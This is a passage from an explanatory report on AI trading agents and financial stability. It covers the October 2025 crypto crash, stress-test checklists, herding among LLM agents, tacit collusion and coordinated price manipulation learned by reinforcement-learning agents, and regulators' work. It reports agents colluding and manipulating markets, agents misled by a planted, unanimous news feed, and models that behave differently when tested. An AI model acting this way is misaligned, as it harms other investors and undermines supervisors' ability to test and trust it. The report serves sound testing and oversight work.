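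Many active participants withdrew from the futures market between 2:30 and 2:45 pm, according to the regulators' preliminary findings in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. A second shortage of liquidity then developed in individual shares, some of which traded at prices that Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* calls absurd. Compliance Week reported that the market as a whole fell more than 5% within minutes, then quickly rebounded. The futures began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

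The selling program followed a fixed rule, so it was not a trading agent, and LLM agents did not yet exist. The public account does not establish whether any of the high-frequency programs had learned their strategies from data. The crash shows that automated selling and the withdrawal of liquidity can together disrupt a market even when the programs are simple.

### The crypto crash of October 2025

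On 10 October 2025, President Trump unexpectedly announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 12% within hours and ETH more than 15%, according to the *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator. Some other coins lost 40% to 60%. Exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions belonging to a reported 1.6 million traders, the largest one-day total on record. ESMA thinks the $19 billion is probably too low. Amberdata's *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counted $9.89 billion by 03:00 UTC the next day.

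Most of the traders had bought with borrowed money. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position in perpetuals. A 10% fall would use up the $1,000, so the exchange closes the position after a 9% fall. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell, the position has lost $1,200 and someone else must cover the extra $200.

#### Who stopped buying?

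Hyperliquid, a derivatives exchange that records its trades on a public ledger, provides the best view of the liquidity. Sepper (2026), in *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)*, added up the offers to buy and sell within 1% of the market price:

| Time (UTC) | Offers within 1% of the price |
|---|---|
| 9 October, 08:00 | $1,124 million |
| 9 October, 20:00 | $987 million |
| 10 October, 08:00 | $742 million |
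| 10 October, 20:00 | $284 million |

A third of the liquidity had gone by the morning of the crash. It is less clear how much more disappeared before the worst selling, because Sepper dates the start of the cascade to about 20:00 and Amberdata dates it to 20:50.

Sepper also measured how many firms or programs the remaining liquidity depended on:

effective number of providers = 1 ÷ (sum of squared market shares)

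The effective number of providers is 2 when two providers supply equal shares of the offers, but 1.2 when one of them supplies 90%. The average effective number across Hyperliquid's markets dropped from 8.7 at 18:00 to 2.8 at 21:00.

Some liquidity providers may have left because the exchanges' rules hurt them. When losses exceed its insurance fund, an exchange closes profitable traders' positions to cover the gap, which is called auto-deleveraging. Chitra found that Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. A market maker often holds a position on one exchange that offsets its position on another, so if one exchange closes the profitable position, the other is no longer hedged. The exchange BitMEX concluded that the losses fell more heavily on market makers than on retail traders, as Jaupi reported in *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*.

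#### Did the forced sales feed on themselves?

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses Hyperliquid's public records to measure how much further forced selling each forced sale causes. It multiplies how far a forced sale lowers the price by how much more forced selling a fall of that size triggers. If the result is 1 or more, each round of forced selling is at least as large as the last and the cascade runs away.

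Between 20:50 and 21:20, $1 million of forced selling lowered the price by about 0.0033%, which set off about $195,000 of further sales. Each round of selling was therefore about a fifth the size of the one before, and the chain died out quickly. Late that evening, the same sale would have lowered the price about 70 times as far but set off only about $32,000 of further sales, because few vulnerable positions remained.

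These figures count against the simplest account of the crash, in which each forced sale caused the next until no borrowers were left. Garcia Seuma attributes the crash's severity to the size of the shock, the number of vulnerable positions and the withdrawal of liquidity. Hyperliquid also has a backstop vault that takes over failing positions, and it absorbed 63% of the forced selling without sending it to the order book. On exchanges without such a vault, forced sales may have done more to trigger further forced sales. The measurement also doesn't cover effects between exchanges, where a forced sale on one lowers the price on all the others.

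Binance, the largest crypto exchange, is harder to study because, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), an earlier paper by Garcia Seuma, it no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. The role of its prices in the crash is also disputed. Binance valued traders' deposits using prices on its own market, where USDe, a coin meant to be worth a dollar, fell to $0.65. A trader who had deposited 10,000 of these coins as security would have been credited with only $6,500. ESMA reports that attackers seem to have caused the drop deliberately by selling large amounts there, and that the lost security forced further liquidations. Binance replied that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before the faulty prices, according to Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained*. If that is right, the error worsened the crash but did not start it, though Binance has an obvious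 interest in saying so.

Nobody has shown how much AI agents contributed to the October 2025 crash. ESMA writes that little is known about the traders involved, and Hyperliquid's public records do not show which accounts belonged to agents. The exchanges' liquidation systems followed fixed rules. The episode is therefore not evidence that agents cause crashes, but it is still a good scenario for testing an agent.

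### What agents learn to do under stress

Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Liquidity Provision*, trained agents by reinforcement learning to manage a $1,000 deposit in a simulated pool. Each agent's inputs were the gap between the pool's price and the outside price, its holdings, the fees it had earned and the cost of a transaction. At regular intervals, the agent could keep its price range or pay to choose a new one. One version of the reward counted only profit, and a cautious version also penalised the agent when its holdings of the risky coin drifted from a target.

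The table shows the average profit in dollars over 1,000 test runs, with the average of the worst 5% of runs in brackets. From left to right, the price becomes more volatile and the cost per transaction rises from $2 to $4 to $6. The learned agents all used a narrow range of fixed width.

| Strategy | Calm | Medium | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit once over a wide range | 12.78 (−15.11) | 4.09 (−36.48) | −2.12 (−57.33) |
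| Re-centre after a set number of trades | 49.72 (6.86) | 5.69 (−36.23) | −5.38 (−62.64) |
| Published formula, with free transactions | 35.18 (11.55) | 15.01 (−26.23) | −3.10 (−56.93) |
| Learned, profit only | 49.91 (9.15) | 6.51 (−35.69) | −0.06 (−52.68) |
| Learned, cautious | 46.11 (9.32) | 2.27 (−8.86) | −0.01 (−0.16) |

The cautious agent did very well for its owner. In medium conditions it gave up about $4 of average profit and cut the average loss in the worst runs from about $36 to $9. In harsh conditions it lost almost nothing because it had mostly learned not to deposit. If every depositor used this agent, there would be little liquidity in harsh conditions, when traders need it most.

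High transaction costs caused the opposite problem. When a transaction cost $2, the profit-only agent moved positions that had ended up far from the current price. At $6, it left them where they were, even when the pool's price was clearly wrong. Such an agent stays in the market, but its deposit may be at prices where nobody can use it.

Chionas and colleagues tested each agent at the same constant volatility it had trained on, so the simulation was gentler than a real crash, in which a calm market can suddenly turn violent. It also assumed each depositor was too small to affect anyone else's trading. The results are good evidence of what an agent learns from these rewards, but only weakly indicate how a market full of such agents would behave.

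*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk, 2026) tested two trading strategies on recorded prices that included the October crash. Both used a learned model's estimates of how the price would change over the next three seconds. One accepted other traders' offers, and the other posted its own. During the crash, the first bet on a fall in bitcoin, held the bet for about 20 seconds instead of the usual one or two, and made a large profit. The second was exposed to adverse selection, because faster traders could sell to it at its old prices before it updated them. An agent with a learned model that can recognise a crash may therefore earn more by joining the selling than by supplying liquidity.

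Neither strategy was tested with realistic delays, so the profits are probably overstated. The records also show that when a single large offer to buy appeared near the market price, the model immediately predicted a rise and the strategy acted on it. Someone could manipulate the strategy by placing such an order and then cancelling it.

### The case for automated providers

Automated market makers and trading programs also make ordinary trading cheaper. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), one of the studies that Gong cites, found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between the best offers to buy and sell shares in large New York-listed companies. A program can update thousands of prices a second, so it runs less risk of trading at an old price and can quote a smaller gap. Investors benefit from the smaller gap every day, while crashes are rare.

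Programs also return quickly. On Hyperliquid, the effective number of providers was back to 6.9 by midnight, three hours after the low. Bitcoin recovered from $102,000 to $115,000 within five days, according to AMINA Bank's *Market Update* (2025). ESMA found no visible effect on traditional markets. *Crypto's biggest crash yet wasn't a failure, but proof the system works* (Bebnev, 2025) took the crash as a sign of strength.

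A recovery within three hours helps people who can wait, but it was too slow for leveraged traders. About 88% of Hyperliquid's forced selling after 20:50 took place within half an hour, and a trader whose position the exchange closed at 21:15 gained nothing when the buyers came back at midnight.

Requiring agents to stay in the market at any price would not solve this, because they would charge more in calm periods to cover the risk, and a provider that goes bankrupt supplies no liquidity. A more promising rule is to let an agent shrink its offers in stages. Chionas and colleagues found that agents free to choose their own price range generally widened it as volatility rose, which leaves some liquidity available at more prices.

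The size of the agent matters too. Sepper shows that if price impact is inversely proportional to the available liquidity, a provider with share w of that liquidity multiplies the impact by 1 ÷ (1 − w) when it leaves. The departure of an agent that supplies 10% of a market's liquidity raises the price impact by 11%, and the departure of one that supplies half doubles it.

### A stress-test checklist

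The owner should run these tests in a simulator where the agent's withdrawal reduces liquidity and falling prices trigger forced sales. Each test needs many runs and a pass mark set in advance. The owner should report the agent's own loss separately from its effect on the market, because the cautious agent above would pass on its own loss but could fail on its market effect. Many of the sizes below come from October 2025, and an owner should adjust them to the market in question.

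| Simulate | Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A 15% fall in an hour, or 50% for a thinly traded coin | Loss relative to holding, and total loss | Either loss exceeds the owner's limit |
| A calm market that turns violent halfway through | When the agent changes its offers or range | It carries on as if the market were calm |
| The loss of 75% of other providers' offers | The cost of selling the agent's inventory | It sells everything at once at any price |
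| The agent's own sudden withdrawal | Price impact of a large sale before and after | Impact rises by more than a quarter |
| One price source 35% too low, then another frozen for ten minutes | Trades and withdrawals based on the bad price | It acts without checking a second source |
| Ledger fees that triple and transactions that wait 30 minutes | What the agent holds while it cannot move | The stuck position breaks a loss limit |
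| An exchange that closes the profitable half of a hedge | Time until the remaining risk is back within limits | The agent still counts the closed half as protection |
| A large order that appears and vanishes within seconds | Changes in the agent's offers | One order moves its prices sharply |
| A return to normal conditions | Time until its offers are back to normal size | It stays away until a person restarts it |

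After deployment, the owner can watch for the same conditions in the live market. Sepper suggests a warning when a market has fewer than three effective providers, and a critical alert when liquidity across the exchange drops more than 30% in 12 hours. Based on readings from October 2025, the critical alert would not have triggered at 08:00 on the day of the crash, when the 12-hour drop was 25%, but would have by 20:00.

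## Testing whether many agents herd or collude

The tests so far have put one agent in a simulated market. In a real market, hundreds of agents may run on the same model or read the same news, and an agent that is safe alone can be dangerous when many others trade the same way. Agents may also learn to compete less aggressively with one another and profit at the expense of everyone else.

### Why a weak correlation matters

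Suppose 400 agents each buy or sell 100 shares with equal probability. If they decide independently, most of the orders cancel out. The standard deviation of their net order is 100 × √400, or 2,000 shares, out of 40,000 traded.

Now suppose every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the net order is then √(1 + (N − 1)ρ) times what it is at ρ = 0, where N is the number of agents. At ρ = 0.05 it is about 9,150 shares, or 4.6 times as large, even though any two agents choose the same side only 52.5% of the time, instead of 50%.

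The same quantity gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

effective number of agents = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The 400 agents count as about 19 independent ones. A thousand would count as just under 20, and the count can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 20 here. Sepper's effective number of providers, from the October 2025 crash, depends only on how large each provider is, so a market with 20 equally large providers would score 20 even if they all ran the same model.

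Comparing two agents would hardly ever reveal a correlation this weak, because telling 0.05 from zero would take about 1,600 test scenarios. The correlation is much easier to detect in the whole group's net order, which has 21 times the variance that independent agents would produce.

A high correlation can have several causes, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell them apart. Agents may be herding, which means copying one another's trades. They may share a model or a data source and so make the same mistake without seeing each other's trades. Or they may all be right, for example because a company has lost its biggest customer and its shares are worth less. Hiding the agents' trades from one another would stop herding but would not prevent shared mistakes.

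### Do language models copy the crowd?

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, reran Cipriani and Guarino's 2009 herding experiment with LLMs in place of people. In the original, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader's private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, was right 70% of the time. Before each trade, everyone chose what to do if their signal was white and what to do if it was blue. A computer then picked one trader, showed that trader the signal and carried out the matching choice. The others saw the trade, and a market maker adjusted the price.

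The experiment had two main versions. In one, the market maker knew there was news and moved the price a lot after each trade, so following the private signal was always best. In the other, the market maker doubted there was any news and moved the price only a little, so copying earlier traders sometimes paid better. The LLM columns show averages across four models.

| Choice | Humans, price moves a lot | LLMs, price moves a lot | Humans, price moves little | LLMs, price moves little |
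|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal on both colours | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow it on one colour, otherwise stay out | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade on either colour | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |

In the 9% of cases where the LLMs made the same trade on either colour, they always traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee trace this to a mistake. In about two thirds of their explanations, the models valued the asset from their own signal alone, which gives 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one. In one session, after a run of sales had lowered the price from 50 to 15.52, an agent with a blue signal reasoned that the asset was still a bargain because 30 is more than 15.52. But the low price already reflected other traders' bad news. Combining that price with a blue signal gives a value of about 7, so the agent was overpaying.

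The LLMs herded less than people partly because they overlooked what other traders knew. This protects a market from some bubbles, but a firm that tries to make its agent more profitable may also make it herd more. When Hansen and Lee told the models when copying other traders would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the version of the experiment where the price moves little. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

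The averages also hide large differences between models. When the price moved a lot, Llama 3 followed its signal on both colours 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 37%, less than the humans did. Another test changed the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded the wrong way in every decision, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largely unaffected. If every agent in a market had run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would have made the same mistake at once without herding.

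In the simulated markets of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), LLMs priced an asset close to its true value and produced only small bubbles, but their strategies varied less than those of human traders. Smaller bubbles make a market more stable, but when strategies vary less, an error in a common strategy affects more of the market.

### What happens when agents share a mistake?

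Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of similarity directly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios and recorded how much each model bought or sold. They then removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value, because agents should agree on that part, and compared the rest.

Averaging the leftover decisions of many models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model. This implies a correlation of nearly 0.5, so by the formula above, even a large number of such models would count as only about two independent ones. More capable models were more alike. Two models from the same company were not detectably more alike than two from different companies. If that holds, a market would gain little variety from firms buying their models from different suppliers.

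The 0.5 figure is probably too high for real trades. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes much of the random variation that would make real agents differ. The link with capability is also less certain than it looks, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models.

They then simulated a market in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random, then replaced more and more of them with LLMs. The more LLMs there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only LLMs trading, the average gap was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. The LLMs had an advantage because they received an estimate of the true value, which the random traders ignored.

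The result reversed when every agent read the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments said that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. If the true value is 120 and the price is 100, an agent that believes the comments values the asset at about 92 to 96, so it sells when it should buy. With only LLMs trading, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

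The test was harsh because the comments were unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. This resembles a successful attack on a shared news feed more than an ordinary day of bad reporting. The experiment still shows that having many agents provides little protection when they all rely on the same source.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) adds a third kind of experiment. It gave eight GPT-4o agents different written roles, such as market maker, speculator or optimist, and let them trade a share worth $28. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28. When it started at $56, it stayed far above $28 for all 15 rounds. The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money. Two of the eight were told to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, which may explain why the price corrected only when it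 started too low.

| | Hansen and Lee | Lopez-Lira | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differs between agents | Private signals | Written roles | Holdings and trades |
| What they share | Price and past trades | Model and market data | News comments, and one model in each market |
| What the experiment measures | Whether agents ignore their own signal | Whether the price returns to true value | Similarity of decisions, and pricing errors |
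| Main result | Less copying than humans | Low prices corrected, high ones not | Better prices with good information, much worse with bad |

Most of the disagreement arises because the experiments gave agents different kinds of evidence. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own evidence and tested whether the agent would use it. They state that they did not study the risk of many firms relying on the same model. Ross and colleagues gave all the agents the same evidence, so an agent added no new information by relying on it, and a model that passed Hansen and Lee's test could easily fail this one.

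Lopez-Lira's result suggests that agents' instructions, as well as their models, affect how similarly they trade. A thousand customers who use one app's default instructions will probably trade more alike than a thousand who write their own. Starting conditions matter too. Ross and colleagues found that agents that started with the same holdings and cash tended to run out of one or the other at about the same time, and then reacted similarly whichever model they used.

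They separate the causes by dividing the variance of the leftover decisions into parts. Suppose 20% comes from the model, 10% from shared news and conditions, and 70% from the individual agent. Two agents on the same model then have a correlation of 0.3, and two on different models have a correlation of 0.1. If 400 agents all use one model, they count as only about three independent agents. If every agent used a different model, they would count as about ten, because shared news and conditions would still correlate their decisions.

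Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, turn this into a theory of systemic risk. Lee also co-authored the herding experiment. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing badly on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail together is less than one in ten million. If a fault in a shared model causes all the failures, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once. Both cases average one failure a day, so a firm that looked only at averages would miss the difference.

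Their model also includes agents that respond to one another. Suppose news leads every agent to sell 100 shares, and each then sells half a share more for every share that the average agent sells. Each agent ends up selling 200 shares. If agents copy others more when markets are under stress, they become correlated even without a shared fault, so a low correlation measured in a calm month may not predict how they will behave in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the risk of a shared model and that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. The numbers in their analysis are illustrative, so regulators can't use them to determine how much dependence is too much.

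### How agents can collude without communicating

Herding agents make the same trade because they copy one another. Colluding agents keep their profits high by holding back from competing. People usually need to talk to collude, but trading agents can learn to do it from prices and profits alone, which economists call tacit collusion.

An example shows why agents can profit by holding back. Two agents learn that the pump manufacturer's shares, now trading at £10, are worth £11. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10p, and for simplicity both pay the final price.

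| | A buys | B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | 3,333 | £10.67 | £1,111 | £1,111 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | 2,500 | £10.50 | £1,250 | £1,250 |
| Only B holds back | 3,750 | 2,500 | £10.63 | £1,406 | £938 |

Both agents do better if both hold back, but each can gain by buying more while the other holds back. If the opportunity came up only once, they would compete. When similar opportunities keep coming up, agent B can respond to a high price by competing hard in later rounds. Agent A gains £156 from buying more once and then loses £139 in each round of competition that follows, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make it unprofitable.

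Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, describes experiments with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which agents learned this kind of behaviour. The simulated market contained a market maker, long-term investors, traders who bought and sold at random, and a few speculators with information about the asset's value. The speculators were reinforcement-learning agents of a type called Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After each trade the agent updates one entry:

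new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience and γ is the weight on future profit. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often as training goes on. The formula has no term for the other agents or for collusion.

The agents nevertheless earned profits above the competitive level when the random traders were very quiet or very active, though not in between. In a quiet market, the agents learned a version of the punishment strategy above. B can't see A's orders, but if the price reaches £10.63 instead of £10.50, somebody has probably bought too much. The agents learned that pushing the price past a threshold led the others to trade aggressively, so they held back.

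This is impossible in a noisy market, because random trades could easily have caused the extra 13p. There the agents traded cautiously because of a learning error. Suppose an aggressive trade earns £55 on average and a cautious one £50, and the agent's estimates are correct. If one unlucky aggressive trade loses £45, the agent's estimate for aggressive trades falls to 0.9 × 55 − 0.1 × 45 = £45, with α = 0.1 and ignoring future profit. The agent now prefers cautious trades, and because it rarely experiments any more, it may never find out that aggressive ones earn more on average. When all the agents make this mistake, they earn more than if they had competed. Goldstein calls the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity".

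Both kinds of collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid. In the example, when the agents hold back, the price ends 50p below the shares' true value instead of 33p, so other investors learn less from it. Market-making agents may also collude. Lopez-Lira cites a 2022 study by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which Q-learning market makers raised their markups when the cost of trading with better-informed people fell, whereas competition should have lowered them.

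Language models may not need long training to reach a similar result. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents set the prices of competing products in a simulated market. They soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how much more they charged. Further tests suggested that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. These agents were selling products, so the study is only indirect evidence about trading.

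### Learning to manipulate a price

Dou, Goldstein and Ji also tested agents that could plan ahead, which the simpler Q-learning agents could not. The planning agents learned to manipulate the market together without exchanging messages. After good news, they bought together and pushed the price above what the news justified. Momentum traders, who buy whatever has been rising, also bought. The planning agents then sold, and the price fell back to its true value.

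Goldstein considers this more worrying than collusion because it makes prices more volatile. It requires traders who follow trends, and the paper does not report how many. A tester can therefore run the simulation with and without these traders. If an agent buys far more after good news when they are present, it is probably trading on their reactions as well as on the news.

### Do the results carry over to real markets?

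Goldstein considers the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets. He argues that people may act differently in a laboratory because they know they are in one, but a Q-learning agent has no such awareness.

This argument is good for a table of numbers but weaker for an LLM, which can read the description of its surroundings and may guess that it is in a test. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised this problem in a speech at the same forum, citing evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*).

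A simulation can also mislead when the agent behaves exactly as it would in reality, because the simulated market differs from a real one. New traders can enter real markets. If a third trader in the pump example has the same information and sees the other two holding back, it can buy 2,500 shares as well. The price then rises to £10.75, the same price three competing traders would have reached, and the first two make £625 each instead of £1,250. Q-learning also usually needs very many rounds under stable rules, while real companies, competitors and regulations keep changing.

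But some real markets look more like the simulations. A handful of firms may supply most of the liquidity in a small company's shares and interact thousands of times a day. A firm can also train its agent in a simulator for as long as it likes before the agent places a real order. Collusion is therefore most plausible where a few similar agents trade repeatedly and newcomers are rare.

Market data have not settled whether trading agents herd or collude. Goldstein points out that researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot compare markets with many learning agents to markets with few. The experiments show how collusion and shared errors could arise, but not how common either is.

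### What central banks are doing about it

In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024) of the Bank of England described both dangers well before most of these experiments. He imagined two trading agents built on neural networks. One, called Val, estimates what assets are worth. If Val beats human traders, investors will move money to it and to similar agents. Competition then reduces the profit on each trade, and the agents borrow more to keep their returns up. The market becomes efficient in good times but fragile in bad ones.

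Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders that nearly collapsed in 1998 before the American central bank coordinated its rescue. He suspected that markets are resilient partly because no human trader can take in everything, so traders pay attention to different things and disagree. Agents that can all process the same enormous amount of data may lose that variety. Hall admitted that this was an intuition, and that new models might make markets more diverse at first.

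His other agent, Flo, predicts what other traders will do. Such an agent might learn to collude, as in the work of Dou, Goldstein and Ji, which he cited. It might also learn that it makes the most money in unstable markets, and so trade in ways that worsen shocks. This would be hard to catch, because the agent could behave normally until a shock came. Hall therefore proposed testing agents in simulated markets with many other agents, training them on the regulator's rule book, and designing stress tests that check what goals an agent has learned as well as whether it stays solvent.

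Hall called the speech a thought experiment and said he was not seeing these problems in the market. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026, he was warning publicly about trading agents, Jakubowski reported. That month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, Business Quarter reported.

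The Bank of England has started to test for herding. After Parliament's Treasury Committee accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, Breeden replied in April 2026 that it was already running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, runs one of the main efforts, Project Logos, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank.

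BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are LLM agents. The researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, divide up their money and respond to limits over time. According to the project's poster, they also want to find out what makes agents trade alike, whether this amplifies stress, and which interventions change it. Breeden hopes to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding, and whether its objectives could include the public interest.

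The project was still under way at BIS's last update in June 2026, which included no results. Its design should help resolve the disagreement between the herding experiments, especially if the researchers vary the model, the instructions and the news separately. It seems less likely to show whether agents collude, which is not among the project's stated aims.

### What a firm can measure

A firm that runs many agents can estimate how alike they are from its own records. For each share, it calculates the variance of the agents' combined order over many periods and divides it by the sum of their individual variances. If the agents trade similar amounts and the ratio is R, then

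average correlation = (R − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

With 40 agents and a ratio of 5, the average correlation is about 0.10, and the group is equivalent to eight independent agents. The firm should use that number when it sets limits on the combined position, and repeat the calculation for days when prices moved sharply.

To find the cause, the firm can replay the same scenarios in a simulator and change one thing at a time:

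| Change | Likely cause if the correlation falls |
|---|---|
| Hide the other agents' trades | Herding |
| Give agents news from different sources | Shared information |
| Move half of the agents to another model | Shared model |
| Rewrite half of the instructions | Shared instructions |
| Vary the agents' starting cash and holdings | Shared limits |

If none of these changes has much effect, the agents may agree because they are responding correctly to the same facts. The firm can check this in the simulator, where it knows the asset's true value, by seeing whether the agents' trades move the price towards that value.

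To test for collusion, the firm first works out what its agents would earn if they competed fully and if they acted as a single trader. If their profits are well above the competitive figure, the firm makes one agent trade aggressively for a few rounds. If the others trade harder in response, then hold back again once it stops, they have probably learned to punish agents that compete. If they barely react, a learning error is a more likely cause of the high profits, and the firm can retrain the agents with more experimentation to see whether they start to compete. The firm can also read the written reasoning of LLM agents, but reasoning that shows no sign of collusion doesn't prove there is none.

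All these tests are limited because the firm has to guess what its competitors' agents are like. It can fill the simulator with copies of its own agent, simple rule-based traders or other public models and see whether the results change, but it can't know which of these simulated markets is closest to the real one.

### What only a supervisor can see

A supervisor can demand order records from many firms and calculate how closely the firms' orders are correlated. Suppose ten firms each sell £20 million of the same bond within a minute. Each sale is within the firm's own limits, but the supervisor can see that together they total £200 million. Order records alone would not show whether the firms used the same model, bought the same data or reacted separately to real news.

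The supervisor would therefore need firms to report which model and version each agent uses, who supplies its data, and which orders it placed. Ross and colleagues suggest disclosing where models come from and auditing correlation across the whole population of agents. In a practical version, the supervisor would send every large firm the same invented scenarios and compare the orders their agents would place. Some scenarios should include a false but plausible news story, because agents that look independent on ordinary days may all act on it. Firms could keep their strategies secret from one another, though not from the supervisor.

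Regulators may find it hard to act on even strong evidence of collusion. Goldstein notes that they have traditionally looked for communication or intent, and agents that learn to hold back just by observing prices provide evidence of neither. He thinks the rules may have to change. Hall would hold the human manager responsible for what the agent does, which avoids having to prove that the agent intended to collude. That is harder to apply when each firm trained its agent separately, no manager knew about the others, and the collusion appeared only once the agents were trading in the same market.

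## What a public ledger shows about an agent, and what it leaves out

A supervisor has to ask firms for their order records, but anyone can read the trades on a public ledger. A developer can also post an agent's training data and code there, or a fingerprint of the model. This has encouraged the bold claim that an agent is transparent if its data, code and trades are all on a public ledger, where anyone can check them and nobody can quietly change them.

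The OECD chapter *AI in finance* (2021) said that combining "black box" AI models with transparent ledgers sounds counter-intuitive at first. It also advised caution about the industry's claims, because most smart contracts in serious use had no connection to AI.

*The Convergence of AI and Distributed Ledger Technology* (2025), by Deutsche Bank and the law firm Clifford Chance, makes a better case for the ledger. It suggests recording each step of an AI system's training, from the first data to later updates, in a form that is hard to alter. This could help firms meet record-keeping rules and go "some way" towards making AI explainable.

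Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list the stronger claim among their field's misconceptions in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, writing that blockchains "make transactions transparent, not reasoning". Several of them work for blockchain companies, so they have little reason to play down what ledgers can do.

### What the claim gets right

A ledger records the order and approximate time of every trade, so an owner can't delete a losing trade afterwards or backdate a winning one. Ethereum, for example, adds a timestamped block about every 12 seconds. An investor in a private fund usually has to trust the manager's figures, but anyone can add up the transfers in and out of a public address and check its balance.

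*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) used public ledger records to estimate gains and losses at 11 crypto projects that present themselves as AI investors. Each project has a treasury, which is the money it invests, and its own token, which the public can buy. Yu and colleagues took every wallet's balance at the end of each day, treated a rise as a purchase and a fall as a sale, and priced both at the day's median. The treasuries were ahead by $34.3 million, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens were down by $191.7 million overall. These totals are estimates because the method counts gifts as purchases and misses anything bought and sold within a day.

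The same records can also show that an agent's marketing is exaggerated. The tokens of another agent, Axelrod, were worth $22.7 million at their peak, but its known treasury never held more than $2,244.

Ledgers also make it easy to detect a substituted model. Suppose an owner posts the hash of a model file on 1 June and gives an auditor a file in September. If the owner has changed even one number in the model, the hashes will not match. Allen and colleagues recommend posting hashes of open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that users can check whether their copy is authentic.

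Each kind of record has its own limits:

| On the ledger | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the training data | A file shown later is the same file | Whether the agent learned from it |
| Training data | What the agent could have learned | What it did learn |
| Training code | The stated training method | Which of many possible models came out |
| Model weights, or their hash | Which model the owner named | Why it decides as it does, and whether it chose a given trade |
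| Smart contract | Which actions the contract allows | Why the agent asked for one of them |
| Transactions | What an address did, and when | Who or what chose to do it |

### The training data and its hash

A matching hash does not show that the agent trained on the file. The owner could have trained the agent on something else, or posted the hashes of 20 files and later shown the auditor only the most respectable file.

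Allen and colleagues describe a similar gap in cameras that sign their pictures as proof of origin. Someone can display an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photograph it, and the camera will sign the result as a genuine photograph. A ledger would preserve both the signature and the false impression it gives.

An auditor can learn more from the training data than from its hash. If the data contains no crashes like the one on 10 October 2025, the agent probably hasn't learned how to handle one. The auditor can also check whether the developer backtested the agent on dates from the training data.

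Allen and colleagues report that existing projects seem to keep the data off the ledger, often where users can't reach it. Deutsche Bank and Clifford Chance propose marketplaces where the data also stays off the ledger and the ledger records only who gained access to it. In some versions, developers could train a model on data they never see. The two firms acknowledge that this could obstruct the quality checks that European Union law requires for high-risk AI systems.

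The company that trained an LLM agent's underlying model rarely publishes its training data, so the agent's owner can post only what they added themselves.

### Why the same data and code can produce different agents

Suppose a developer trains an agent to withdraw its liquidity when a market becomes dangerous. The agent calculates

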